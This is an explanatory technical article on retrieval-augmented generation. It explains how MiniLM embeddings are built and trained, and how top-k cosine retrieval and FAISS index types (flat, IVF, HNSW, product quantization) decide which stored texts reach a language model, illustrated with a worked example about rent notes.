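# Retrieval-augmented generation and vector stores: how top-k retrieval with MiniLM and FAISS decides what a language model sees

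## What does a language model see when its answer depends on retrieval?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word fragment after another. Before the model answers, a search step fetches texts from a store and adds them to the prompt, the text the model receives as input. The store may hold company documents, medical guidelines, source code or all of Wikipedia. It may also hold the memories of an AI agent, which is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as search. These memories are short texts that the agent saved from earlier work or conversation. Only the few stored texts that rank highest for the current query reach the model.

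### Why models need outside text

A language model stores what it learnt during training in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) lists three weaknesses of knowledge stored this way. The model may state falsehoods fluently about subjects it learnt poorly, which is called hallucination. Its training data ends on some date, so later events are missing. The data also lacks specialised and private material, such as internal documents, proprietary code or a particular tenant's rent.

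Pasting the whole store into the prompt avoids the need for retrieval, and Roitman's guide to choosing a method favours this when the collection fits into the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. Many collections do not fit, and when one does, the model has to process all of it again for every question. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that on patients' records, retrieval by embeddings matched or exceeded a long-context baseline in recalling facts, while the models processed 69% fewer tokens (the word fragments in which models read text). This is one benchmark on one kind of document, so the result may not hold for others, but it shows that a model can skip most of the text without losing accuracy.

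Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, where they joined a trained language model to a searchable index of Wikipedia. They called the knowledge in the model's parameters parametric memory and the index non-parametric memory, and pointed out that people can read and edit the index directly. Document search is older than retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) starts its chapter on retrieval with the classical search tools, word counts and vector space models, before turning to RAG. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) reviews 128 highly cited studies and treats the 2020 design as the standard baseline for all of them.

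One of the 2020 experiments shows how much an answer can depend on the store. Lewis and colleagues took 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each post. They kept the model the same and changed only the store, using an index of Wikipedia from either 2016 or 2018. The system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the years didn't match, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders with the 2018 index, and to 4% for the 2018 leaders with the 2016 index.

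### From document to prompt

Before anyone asks a question, a RAG system splits long documents into chunks, which it will embed and retrieve as single units. It does this because the embedding model and the language model can each take in only a limited amount of text. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million non-overlapping 100-word chunks. Other systems let neighbouring chunks overlap, which lowers the risk of splitting important information, according to *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025). *ARCeR* (2025), an agent that writes definitions for cyber ranges (simulated networks for security training), uses chunks of 1,000 characters with an overlap of 200. A short personal note forms a single chunk.

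An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers (or vector) built so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. *Free to play* (2024), UN Trade and Development's account of building its own RAG application, gives the example of "mountain" and "hill", which are spelled differently but have nearby embeddings. MiniLM, a small embedding model, produces 384 numbers for each text. The system keeps the texts and their embeddings in a vector store, along with an index for finding the nearest vectors. FAISS is a software library that builds and searches such indexes.

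The system embeds the question, compares the resulting vector with the stored ones, and takes the k texts whose vectors are closest. A program copies those texts into a template with the question and some instructions. *SciRet* (2026), a study of retrieval from scientific literature, instructs its model to answer only from the retrieved passages and to cite them by number. The language model runs last, with the filled template as its input.

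Nobile, Adelmann and Sadr (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Scientific Code Understanding*, describe a complete retrieval-augmented system for a large C++ codebase, with a store of 8,013 entries. For each question, a FAISS search returns about 20 candidates, and the system adds entries whose file or function names appear in the question. It then reorders the candidates and discards weak or repetitive ones. The default k is 5, and the system may add a few structurally related entries before it builds the prompt, so the model sees well under 1% of the store.

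### How the ranking picks its k texts

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a query vector q and a text vector d it is

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The numerator, the dot product, multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The denominator divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions count. Vectors pointing the same way have a similarity of 1, and vectors at right angles, which stand for unrelated texts, have a similarity of 0. Lewis and colleagues ranked by the dot product alone, which gives the same order whenever all the stored vectors have equal length.

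The top k can then be defined in one line:

top-k(q) = the set S of k stored texts for which the sum of cos(q, d) over all texts d in S is largest

This is equivalent to choosing the k texts with the highest similarities, but writing it as a sum shows that each text contributes independently. The formula has no term for how much the chosen texts resemble one another or for whether the set as a whole answers the question.

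A toy example with two-dimensional embeddings shows the effect. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but with two, each text is an arrow of length 1 on a sheet of paper. The angles are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The store contains five personal notes, and the arrow for the query, "How much is my rent and when is it due?", points at 0 degrees.

| Note | Text | Angle | Similarity to the query | Rank |
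|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "My rent is 1,450 a month." | 20° | 0.940 | 1 |
| B | "Monthly rent: 1,450." | 22° | 0.927 | 2 |
| C | "I pay 1,450 in rent every month." | 24° | 0.914 | 3 |
| D | "The rent is due on the 5th." | −35° | 0.819 | 4 |
| E | "My favourite restaurant is the Thai place on Mill Street." | 70° | 0.342 | 5 |

With k = 3, the prompt contains notes A, B and C, so the model gets the amount three times and never gets the date. Note D is clearly relevant, but it is left out only because three wordings of a different fact are somewhat closer to the query. Raising k to 4 would include D, but if the user then saved a fourth wording of the amount at, say, 26 degrees from the query (similarity 0.899), D would be left out again.

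*ARCeR* first used a plain cosine ranking, but it "frequently returned the same chunk multiple times", which left less room for anything else the model needed. *ARCeR* then switched to a rule that penalises repetition.

### Counting what the ranking missed

Recall@k is the share of the texts needed for a query that appear in its top k. If N is the set of needed texts,

recall@k = |top-k(q) ∩ N| / |N|

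where the vertical bars stand for the number of texts in a set. The rent question needs one note with the amount and the note with the date, for instance A and D, so recall@3 is 1/2. Much depends on how the evaluator draws up N. Someone who marks every note about rent as relevant gets a recall@3 of 3/4 for the same result. Precision@3, the share of the retrieved texts that are relevant, then comes out at a perfect 1, although the prompt lacks half of the answer.

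The size of k also limits recall. In *SciRet*, every query has three relevant documents, so recall@1 cannot exceed 1/3 however good the search is. In the largest collection tested, labelled 15K, embedding search alone found 40% of the relevant documents at k = 3, 56% at k = 5, 79% at k = 10 and 92% at k = 20. The study calls these documents "pseudorelevant", a term for documents treated as relevant when there are no human judgements of relevance, so the steep rise with k is more reliable than the exact values.

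Lewis and colleagues compared their system's retrievals with human annotations on a fact-checking task. The first retrieved text came from an article that annotators had marked as evidence in 71% of cases, and at least one of the top ten did in 90%. For the remaining one claim in ten, the model received no text from a marked article. These figures can overstate how often the model received the evidence it needed, because they are based on matching article titles, and a 100-word chunk from the right article may still lack the relevant sentence.

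### What happens to the text at rank k + 1

The model receives only the top k texts, so a text at rank k + 1 has no influence on the answer, even if it is correct, up to date, and its similarity score is only a thousandth below that of the text at rank k. Roitman calls this a retrieval miss when the missing text is relevant. Nobile and colleagues list it as a limitation of their own system, because the model cannot reason about code that the search failed to retrieve. Brown and colleagues used a RAG tool to extract data from the articles in their review of the field. They warned that the retrieved passages might not contain key data, and they checked the entries against the original articles.

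When retrieval misses the relevant text, a model can sometimes answer from its parameters instead. On a set of general-knowledge questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system still answered 11.8% correctly when none of the retrieved texts contained the answer. Those questions concerned public facts, which training data tends to cover. It does not cover the due date of one tenant's rent. A model that receives notes A, B and C can report that the date is missing, or it can guess. A natural guess would be "the first of the month", which is wrong in this case.

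The similarities themselves usually get lost on the way to the prompt too. In the 2020 design they still shaped the output. The system worked out the probability of an answer for each retrieved document separately and weighted it by the retrieval score, roughly as follows (the formula is for the variant that relies on one document for a whole answer):

p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(document | question) × p(answer | question, document)

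with the sum running over the top k. A document with a low score therefore counted for little. Systems that paste all the texts into a single prompt have no such weights. Roitman's standard template prints the source, the page and the text of each result, without a score. In the system of Nobile and colleagues the search function returns a distance with every entry, but the prompt context that they describe consists of text and metadata such as file paths and function names. Once two notes are lines in a prompt, 0.940 and 0.342 look alike. Nor does plain top-k have a minimum score, so with k = 5 the restaurant note would arrive alongside the notes about rent. That does no harm here, because the content of the note gives it away. A weak match on the right topic with the wrong facts is harder to spot.

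Some newer systems let the model search more than once. *A-RAG* (2026) gives the model an embedding search tool that returns five chunks per call by default, and in both *A-RAG* and *ARCeR* the model writes its own queries. A model that had retrieved three amounts and no date could use such a tool to search for "rent due date", and would probably find note D at the top. This works when the retrieved texts make it obvious that something is missing. Suppose instead that the question had been only about the amount, and that a note at rank 4 recorded a rent increase last month. Notes A, B and C would agree with one another, and nothing in the prompt would give the model a reason to search again.

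## How does MiniLM turn a text into a vector?

The angles in the rent example were invented. In a working system they come from the embedding model, here all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a free English model from 2021. Its model card, Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2*, describes it as an encoder for sentences and short paragraphs. The model was developed during a community week organised by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. "L6" stands for six layers.

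### One note, step by step

A program called a tokenizer puts note A, "My rent is 1,450 a month.", into lower case and splits it into word pieces, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. *MiniLM* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced this family of models, gives the example of "forecasted", which becomes "forecast" and "ed". Punctuation marks are separate pieces, so "1,450" becomes "1", a comma and "450". The note has nine pieces, and a special marker at each end brings the count to 11.

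A lookup table holds a vector of 384 numbers for each of the 30,522 pieces in the vocabulary. The model fetches the 11 vectors and adds a second vector to each to encode the piece's position in the text. At this stage, "rent" has the same table entry whether the text is about a flat or a torn shirt.

Six transformer layers then mix information between the pieces. The main operation in each layer is self-attention. From the vector of every piece, the layer computes three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value (this query has nothing to do with the user's question). It compares every query with every key:

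A = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d)

Q and K are tables with the query and key vectors as rows, and d is the length of those vectors. The softmax function turns each row of results into positive weights that add up to 1. For note A, the table A has 11 rows and 11 columns. The new vector for "rent" is the sum of the 11 value vectors, weighted by the numbers in the "rent" row. Each layer does this 12 times in parallel, with different learnt numbers each time and vectors of length 32, and joins the results. A small network then processes each piece separately before the next layer starts. By the end, the vector for "rent" also carries information from "month" and "450".

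The output is still 11 vectors, h₁ to h₁₁, and the store needs one. The training script, Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2 / train_script.py*, averages them number by number, which is called mean pooling, and divides the result by its length:

m = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h₁₁) / 11

e = m / ‖m‖

The average includes the two markers but not padding, the filler added to make texts processed together equal in length. The vector e is the embedding. Every embedding has length 1, so the dot product of two embeddings is their cosine similarity. A single word and a full paragraph both become 384 numbers, which take 1,536 bytes at four bytes each.

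### Distilling a large model into a small one

The numbers inside these layers come from two stages of training, distillation and then contrastive training on pairs of texts. In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to reproduce what happens inside a large one (the teacher). Wang and colleagues at Microsoft wanted a replacement for BERT that needed less computation. BERT is a text model from 2018 whose base version has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 109 million parameters.

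Earlier methods often copied the teacher layer by layer, which forces the designer to decide which student layer should imitate which teacher layer. Wang and colleagues copied only the self-attention of the teacher's last layer. Teacher and student read the same text, each produces its attention table A, and training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between matching rows, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The attention table records how strongly the pieces draw on one another, but not what they pass on. So the student also imitates a second table, computed from the value vectors V:

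VR = softmax(V Vᵀ / √d)

Each entry in VR reflects how similar the values of two word pieces are. Training minimizes the total loss, which is the sum of the two divergences. Both tables have one row and one column per word piece, however long the vectors are, so a student with 384 numbers per piece can imitate a teacher with 768 without an extra step to convert between the two sizes.

The second table improved results modestly. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, a six-layer student with 384-number vectors scored 72.4 with it and 71.0 without it. Copying layer by layer gave 71.6. A student of this size has 22 million parameters and ran 5.3 times faster than BERT-base on the same graphics processor (GPU). When trained from a stronger teacher through a medium-sized intermediate model, the student averaged 79.6 over eight language tests, against 81.5 for BERT-base.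 Most of the gap came from a test of whether sentences are grammatical, where the student scored 47.5 against 58.9. On the other seven tests, it scored within two points of BERT-base or beat it.

These scores don't apply directly to the embedding model, because all-MiniLM-L6-v2 comes from a different student model. According to the card for Hugging Face's *MiniLM*, that student keeps only every second layer of a 12-layer MiniLM. Microsoft had distilled the 12-layer model from an in-house model the size of BERT-base. The paper's six-layer results are a good guide to the embedding model's size and speed, but a weaker guide to its quality.

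### Making embeddings comparable

A model like BERT does not produce useful sentence embeddings by itself. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) averaged BERT's output vectors for each sentence and measured how well the cosine similarities between sentences matched human similarity ratings. The correlation averaged 54.81 across seven datasets, where 100 is perfect agreement. Using only the output vector for the marker at the start of each sentence gave 29.19. Both methods did worse than GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. Averaging the GloVe vectors in each sentence scored 61.32.

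BERT can compare two sentences well if it reads them together, as a cross-encoder, but this requires a separate run for every pair. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes 49,995,000 runs, or about 65 hours on the GPU that Reimers and Gurevych used. They instead sent each sentence through the network alone, pooled the output and compared the resulting vectors. This takes 10,000 runs, which took about 5 seconds, plus about a hundredth of a second to compute the similarities. This setup is called a siamese network because both sentences go through the same network, and a model used this way is called a bi-encoder.

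Reimers and Gurevych then trained the network so that its vectors became comparable. They used a million sentence pairs labeled contradiction, entailment or neutral. A small classifier predicted the label from the two embeddings u and v and their difference |u − v|, and they used its errors to adjust the network underneath. This raised the average correlation from 54.81 to 74.89 for the base-sized model. On another dataset they trained with triplets of a sentence, a related one and an unrelated one. The loss for a triplet falls to zero once the related sentence is closer to the first than the unrelated one is by a fixed margin.

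The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 keeps the shared network and the averaging but drops the classifier. Its second stage of training resembles triplet training, except that the model has to tell each text apart from about a thousand others at once.

### Contrastive training on a billion pairs

The models whose names begin with "all" were trained on more than a billion text pairs, according to *Pretrained Models*, part of the documentation for Sentence Transformers, the software library that grew out of Sentence-BERT. The pairs need no labels, because two texts count as a match if they occurred together. For example, the training script has a reader for Reddit data, which pairs a response with the text it responds to.

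With the recorded settings, each training step takes 1,024 pairs. The script embeds both sides and computes the similarity of every first text to every second text. If sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the first text of pair i and the second text of pair j, and n is the number of pairs, the loss is

loss = −(1 / 2n) Σᵢ [ log( e^(20·sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(20·sᵢⱼ) ) + log( e^(20·sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(20·sⱼᵢ) ) ]

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right second text for a given first text, if more similar texts are more likely to be picked. The second fraction is the probability of picking the right first text for a given second text. The loss is small when both are close to 1.

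Here is a batch of three pairs with invented similarities. Each question belongs with the note on the diagonal.

| | "My rent is 1,450 a month." | "The rent is due on the 5th." | "My favourite restaurant is the Thai place on Mill Street." |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How much is my rent?" | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| "When do I pay the rent?" | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| "Where do I like to eat?" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

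Multiplying the first row by 20 gives 16, 14 and 2. The probability of the right note is e¹⁶ / (e¹⁶ + e¹⁴ + e²) = 0.881, and its negative logarithm is 0.127. The second row also gives 0.127, and the third gives 0.00006, so the rows average 0.085. For the columns, the probabilities of the right question are 0.953, 0.731 and 0.99994. Their negative logarithms are 0.049, 0.313 and 0.00006, which average 0.121. The loss for the batch is the mean of the two averages, 0.103.

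Most of the loss comes from the middle column. The note about the due date has a similarity of 0.75 to its own question and 0.70 to the question about the amount, so training changes the parameters to raise the first number and lower the second. The restaurant pair adds almost nothing to the loss because its texts are already far from the others. The model therefore learns more from a batch that contains similar texts from different pairs. Such texts are more likely to appear together in large batches, and also when each block of 128 pairs comes from a single dataset, as it does in this script.

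The factor of 20 matters because cosine similarities only range from -1 to 1. Suppose that in a batch of 1,024 pairs, every text had a similarity of 1 to its partner and 0 to everything else. Without the factor, the probability of the right partner would be e / (e + 1,023), or about 0.3%, and the loss would stay high even though the embeddings separate the pairs perfectly. With the factor, the probability exceeds 99.999%.

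The loss treats every other text in the batch as a wrong match, even when it would fit. The script leaves out a pair if one of its texts is already in the batch, but this catches only exact copies. If notes A and B were paired with two wordings of the same question, training would push each note away from a question it answers. Such cases are probably rare enough in a varied collection to do little harm. A more lasting effect is that texts end up close together when they are likely to occur together. A note with last year's rent is as plausible a partner for "How much is my rent?" as a note with this year's, and the loss doesn't favor the correct one.

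### Long texts and mixed texts

By default, the model cuts off any input beyond 256 word pieces, according to its Hugging Face model card. If a 600-piece tenancy agreement is stored as one chunk with the due date near the end, changing or deleting the date would not change the embedding. The store still holds the full text, so the date reaches the prompt if the chunk makes the top k for some other reason. But the embedding contains no information about the date for a question to match. The program runs normally, so the person who built the store may not notice.

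Training used even shorter texts, with a maximum of 128 pieces, the script's default, which the recorded command leaves unchanged. The model still embeds text between pieces 128 and 256, although the contrastive stage never included texts that long. At four characters a piece, the 1,000-character chunks in *ARCeR* would come to roughly 250 pieces of ordinary English, just under the 256-piece limit. Code and technical names usually break into more pieces, so chunks containing them could exceed it.

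Averaging also affects chunks that fit. A sentence of 10 pieces in a chunk of 200 supplies only a twentieth of the vectors in the average. In the rent store, assuming for simplicity that two notes saved together get a vector halfway between their separate ones, combining note A at 20 degrees with the restaurant note at 70 degrees gives a vector at 45 degrees. Its similarity to the query is 0.707, down from 0.940 for note A alone and below note D's 0.819. Combining A with D, which is at −35 degrees, gives a vector at −7.5 degrees. This scores 0.991, higher than either note alone, because the query is about both facts. Putting several facts in one chunk can therefore help retrieval when people ask about them together, but hurts it when they ask about them separately.

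MiniLM can work well on very short texts. Lewis (2026), in *Structured Distillation for Personalized Agent Memory*, used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to search past conversations with a coding agent. A language model first condensed each exchange from an average of 371 tokens to 38, keeping what the exchange had achieved and one distinguishing detail. Lewis then ran 201 queries against both the condensed and the original text. Condensing caused no statistically significant loss in any of the 20 vector-search configurations, but it made keyword search worse in all 20 of its configurations. The original text may have been at a disadvantage, because its chunks averaged about 1,500 characters and, if the same model embedded them, many would have exceeded its 256-piece limit. Language models also did most of the grading, and all the conversations came from one developer.

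### One vector for every possible question

MiniLM turns the user's question into a vector through the same steps it uses for the notes. The system then compares the question with each note only through the dot product of their finished vectors. The question isn't available when the system embeds a note about the rent, so the same vector has to serve for questions about the amount, the date or the landlord. The model also doesn't distinguish questions from answers, so a stored copy of the question would get a similarity of 1 even though it doesn't contain the answer.

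Reimers and Gurevych measured how much accuracy is lost by encoding texts separately, using pairs of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. Two arguments counted as similar only if they made the same claim for the same reason. When training and test data covered the same topics, their bi-encoder reached a correlation of 74.13, close to the cross-encoder's 74.84. On a topic left out of training, the bi-encoder dropped to 50.65 and the cross-encoder to 57.23. Reimers and Gurevych attribute the gap to the cross-encoder's ability to compare two sentences word by word, whereas the bi-encoder has to map sentences from an unfamiliar topic to suitable vectors before comparing them. Personal notes are full of names and habits that no training set covered, so the result for the unfamiliar topic is probably the better guide to how retrieval performs on them. The experiment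 used BERT-sized models, and training on a billion pairs may have narrowed the gap since.

### Cost and quality in 2026

The model is five years old and still popular. Superlinked's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, a reference page from a company that sells search software, reports more than 200 million downloads a month in August 2026, ahead of every other embedding model on Hugging Face. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, because an automated test that fetches the model can add to the total every time it runs.

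Much of MiniLM's appeal is how little storage and hardware it needs. Hugging Face's file list for *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* gives the size of the weights as 90.9 MB, and the licence allows commercial use. Lewis chose the model because it runs on a single developer's machine without a GPU, but acknowledged that larger models would match meanings better. The embeddings of all 12,427 condensed exchanges take up about 19 MB. Running the embedding model locally can also protect privacy, because personal notes don't have to leave the machine to be embedded. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) cites privacy and the price of commercial models as reasons to run agents on small local models, and its framework includes a vector memory.

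The loss in quality is harder to determine. Among its original models, Sentence Transformers recommends all-mpnet-base-v2 for the best quality and describes all-MiniLM-L6-v2 as five times faster and still good. This compares MiniLM only with a model of its own generation, not with newer ones.

Superlinked's *sentence-transformers/all-MiniLM-L6-v2* reports how well the model finds duplicates of 1,039 physics forum questions among 38,314 others. The model scored 0.4698 on nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant texts near the top of the first ten. If every question had exactly one duplicate, a system that always ranked it third would score 0.5, and one that always ranked it fourth would score 0.43. Real results mix high rankings with complete misses, so with a small k some questions would get no duplicate. Physics questions are a specialised subject, and one dataset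 can't establish how far the model trails embedding models released since 2021. Lewis's memory experiment can't establish this either, because it varied the stored text and the search method but kept the same embedding model.

Sentence Transformers warns that models at the top of a leaderboard do not necessarily do well on a particular user's task, and advises trying several. This is easiest before the store fills up. Each model maps texts to vectors in its own way, so a query embedded with a new model can't be compared with notes embedded by the old one. Anyone who switches has to embed the whole store again, which is a reason to keep the original model in an existing system.

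## How does FAISS find the nearest vectors?

Once MiniLM has turned the stored texts and the question into vectors, FAISS, a free library that Meta released in 2017, finds the k stored vectors closest to the question's. *The Faiss Library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a toolbox of search methods that doesn't compute embeddings, runs inside the calling program rather than as a separate service, and lacks features such as letting several programs write at once. Vector databases add these database features. Milvus uses FAISS as one of its core engines, and Pinecone initially relied on it.

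The central object in FAISS is the index. A program adds vectors to it, then passes it a query vector and a value of k. The index returns the ids of k stored vectors along with their scores. It holds no text, so the program needs its own table linking each id to a note. If the table doesn't match the index, the prompt can contain the wrong note even when the search finds the right vector.

### Exact search

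The simplest indexes, IndexFlatIP and IndexFlatL2, compare the query with every stored vector. IndexFlatIP computes the dot product, also called the inner product (IP), and returns the k vectors with the largest products. IndexFlatL2 computes the straight-line, or L2, distance and returns the k closest vectors. Both keep a list of the k best vectors so far and replace the worst whenever they find a better one. Searching a million MiniLM vectors this way takes 384 million multiplications per query. According to FAISS's *Guidelines to choose an index*, a wiki page last edited in March 2026, only these flat indexes guarantee exact results.

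For embeddings of length 1, both indexes give the same order. Expanding the squared distance between a query q and a text d shows why:

‖q − d‖² = (q − d) · (q − d) = ‖q‖² + ‖d‖² − 2 (q · d)

If both vectors have length 1, the first two terms are 1 each, and q · d is the cosine similarity. So

‖q − d‖² = 2 − 2 cos(q, d)

The right-hand side falls as the cosine rises, so the text with the smallest distance has the largest cosine. In the rent store, note A's similarity of 0.940 gives a squared distance of 0.121. The squared distance is 0.362 for note D, which has the due date, and 1.316 for the restaurant note.

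FAISS reports the squared distance, according to its *Notes on MetricType and distances*. A good match has a high score in IndexFlatIP but a low one in IndexFlatL2. A program that keeps only results scoring above 0.5 would therefore keep the four rent notes and drop the restaurant with IndexFlatIP, but do the opposite with IndexFlatL2.

The two indexes can disagree when the stored vectors have different lengths. If the restaurant vector had length 3, its dot product with the query would be 3 × 0.342 = 1.026, and IndexFlatIP would rank it above every rent note. If note A had length 3 instead, its squared distance would be 1 + 9 − 2 × 3 × 0.940 = 4.36, and IndexFlatL2 would rank it last, behind the restaurant. The cosine ranking would stay the same in both cases because it depends only on the vectors' directions.

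*VIBE* (Jääsaari, Hyvönen and colleagues, 2025) points out that most text embedding models normalise their output by default. Unnormalised vectors can still get into the index when a programmer averages MiniLM's output by hand and forgets the final division, or stores the average of two embeddings. The average of notes A and E, which are 50 degrees apart, has a length of only 0.906. The FAISS documentation recommends normalising vectors before adding them and before searching. An unnormalised query does less harm because it changes the scores but not their order, as long as the stored vectors have length 1.

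### Storage and time

A MiniLM embedding takes 1,536 bytes (384 numbers of 4 bytes each), so the embeddings for a million texts take about 1.5 GB, and those for a billion take about 1.5 TB. FAISS normally keeps them all in RAM.

In *GovScape*, Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025) built a public search system for 70 million pages of US government PDFs and tested several FAISS indexes on 500,000 of the pages, using queries from their search log. The flat index, which does exact search, answered 8 queries a second, or one every 125 milliseconds. Exact search time grows in proportion to the size of the store, so at that rate a search of all 70 million pages would take 17.5 seconds.

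Approximate search avoids most of this work but may miss some of the true nearest vectors. FAISS's documentation gives the example of a method that is wrong 10% of the time but runs ten times faster or needs a tenth of the memory. Approximate search uses three main shortcuts, which systems often combine.

### Searching only the nearest cells

An inverted file index (IVF) sorts the vectors into cells in advance. A clustering algorithm, k-means, places a chosen number of centre points among the vectors, and each vector joins the list of its nearest centre. To answer a query, the index compares it with all the centres, picks the closest few and searches only their lists. The parameter nprobe sets how many lists it searches. With N vectors in K cells of equal size, the number of comparisons is

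K + nprobe × N / K

For a million vectors, 1,000 cells and an nprobe of 10, this comes to 11,000 comparisons, about 1% of an exact search. More cells make the lists shorter but add centres to compare. Setting the derivative, 1 − nprobe × N / K², to zero gives the best number of cells:

K = √(nprobe × N)

In the example this is about 3,162 cells, which reduces the total to about 6,325 comparisons. Douze and colleagues treat the formula as a rough guide because real cells differ in size and an index with more cells needs a higher nprobe for the same accuracy. The FAISS wiki recommends between 4√N and 16√N cells for stores of up to a million vectors.

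Suppose the rent store has three cells, with centres at 22, −45 and 70 degrees. Notes A, B and C belong to the first, note D to the second and the restaurant note to the third. The query at 0 degrees is closest to the centre at 22 degrees. With nprobe = 1 and k = 4, the index searches only that cell, returns A, B and C, and marks the fourth place as empty. It never compares the query with note D, which exact search would rank fourth. With nprobe = 2, the index also searches the cell at −45 degrees and finds note D.

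This method becomes more useful as the store grows. Douze and colleagues timed searches in stores of up to a billion image descriptions, each a vector of 128 numbers. Search time grew as the number of vectors to the power of 0.29 when they required the search to find the true nearest vector in half of all cases, and to the power of 0.45 when they required 99%. A tenfold larger store therefore takes about 2 times as long to search at the lower requirement and 2.8 times as long at the higher one, compared with ten times for exact search.

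### Following links through a graph

An HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) index links each vector to a limited number of others. It also places a few randomly chosen vectors in upper layers, where links span longer distances. A search starts from an entry point in the top layer and repeatedly moves to the linked vector closest to the query. When no linked vector is closer, the search drops to the layer below and continues from there.

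The bottom layer contains every vector. Here the search keeps a list of the best candidates so far and follows their links, starting with the candidate closest to the query. The parameter efSearch sets the length of this list. The search ends when the list is full and no unexplored candidate is closer to the query than the worst entry. It then returns the k best entries. With an efSearch of 1, it would stop at the first vector without a closer neighbour, even if a much better match lay elsewhere in the graph. A longer list takes more comparisons but lets the search follow other routes.

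HNSW balances links to near neighbours with links to more distant vectors. If each note had two links, both to its nearest neighbours, notes A, B and C would link only to one another, and a search that reached them could not get out.

HNSW needs no training and accepts new vectors at any time. Its links take up about 256 extra bytes of memory per vector in a typical configuration. A FAISS HNSW index also doesn't support removing vectors, so if a user deletes a note, the program has to rebuild the index or filter out that note at each search.

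### Compressing the vectors

Product quantization (PQ) replaces each vector with a short code. For MiniLM, it could cut the 384 numbers into 48 pieces of 8. For each of the 48 positions, k-means learns 256 typical pieces from a sample of vectors. The index then stores the number of the most similar typical piece in place of the real one. A number from 0 to 255 fits into one byte, so the whole vector takes

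48 pieces × 1 byte = 48 bytes

This is 1/32 of the original size, and a million texts take 48 MB. The index stores the typical pieces only once, which adds 48 × 256 × 8 × 4 = 393,216 bytes, or about 0.4 MB.

The query stays uncompressed. The index multiplies each of its 48 pieces by each of the 256 typical pieces for that position and saves the 12,288 results in a table. To score a stored text, it looks up and adds 48 entries from the table instead of doing 384 multiplications.

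The length of the code determines the accuracy, and the builder has to choose it before adding any vectors. Because the scores are only estimates, texts with nearly equal similarities can change places, as notes B and C could, since their similarities differ by 0.013. Many systems use the codes to fetch a shortlist of perhaps 100 texts, then compute exact similarities for those. This corrects the order within the shortlist, but it can't recover a text missing from it, and the system has to keep the full vectors somewhere.

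With compression alone, FAISS still compares the query with every stored text. An IVFPQ index also groups the vectors into cells, so the search examines the short codes in only a few of them. RaBitQ, another compression method in FAISS, stores each vector as one bit per number plus 8 bytes of overhead. The table applies the formulas from the FAISS wiki to MiniLM embeddings.

| Index | What trades speed or memory for accuracy | Bytes per text | One million texts |
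|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | nothing, always exact | 1,536 | 1.54 GB |
| IVF without compression | nprobe | about 1,536 | about 1.54 GB |
| HNSW with M = 32 (up to 64 links per vector) | efSearch | 1,792 | 1.79 GB |
| PQ with 48 pieces | code length | 48 | 0.05 GB |
| RaBitQ | bits per number | 56 | 0.06 GB |

### Measured speed and accuracy

Benchmarks of approximate search usually report the share of the true k nearest vectors that the index returns. This is also called recall, but "index recall" is a clearer name, because recall@k as defined earlier counts the texts needed to answer the question. In the original rent example with k = 3, exact search has an index recall of 1, yet the prompt lacks the due date.

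Huang and colleagues obtained these results on their 500,000 pages, with k = 10:

| Index | Build time (seconds) | Queries per second | Size (MB) | Index recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.5 | 8 | 2,933 | 1.000 |
| IVF | 596 | 500 | 2,960 | 0.967 |
| IVFPQ | 620 | 414 | 1,588 | 0.983 |
| HNSW | 101 | 750 | 3,062 | 0.9998 |

HNSW was about 94 times faster than exact search and missed only two of every 10,000 true neighbours. Huang and colleagues still chose IVFPQ for their full system because memory becomes scarce at 70 million pages. IVFPQ had higher recall than plain IVF, which compression alone can't explain, so the two indexes presumably ran with different settings.

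An approximate index takes longer to build than a flat one, so it saves time overall only after enough queries. By these figures, HNSW takes about 100 seconds longer to build and saves about 124 milliseconds per query, so it needs roughly 800 queries to make up the difference. IVF needs about 4,800. This is consistent with the FAISS wiki's advice to use a flat index if you plan only 1,000 to 10,000 searches.

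Compression can greatly reduce recall in larger stores. In tests on 100 million image vectors, *NeuRoute* (2026) reports that an index with cells and compressed codes answered 110,360 queries a second at a recall of 24.7%, and its recall never rose above 68.5%. The same kind of index without compression reached 99.1% at about 309 queries a second, while HNSW came close to perfect recall at 28,084 queries a second. *NeuRoute* proposes a competing method, so its tests may not show the older ones at their best. Some limit on recall is still likely with compression, because even an index that searches every cell ranks the vectors by estimated similarities. Recomputing exact scores for a shortlist would raise that limit.

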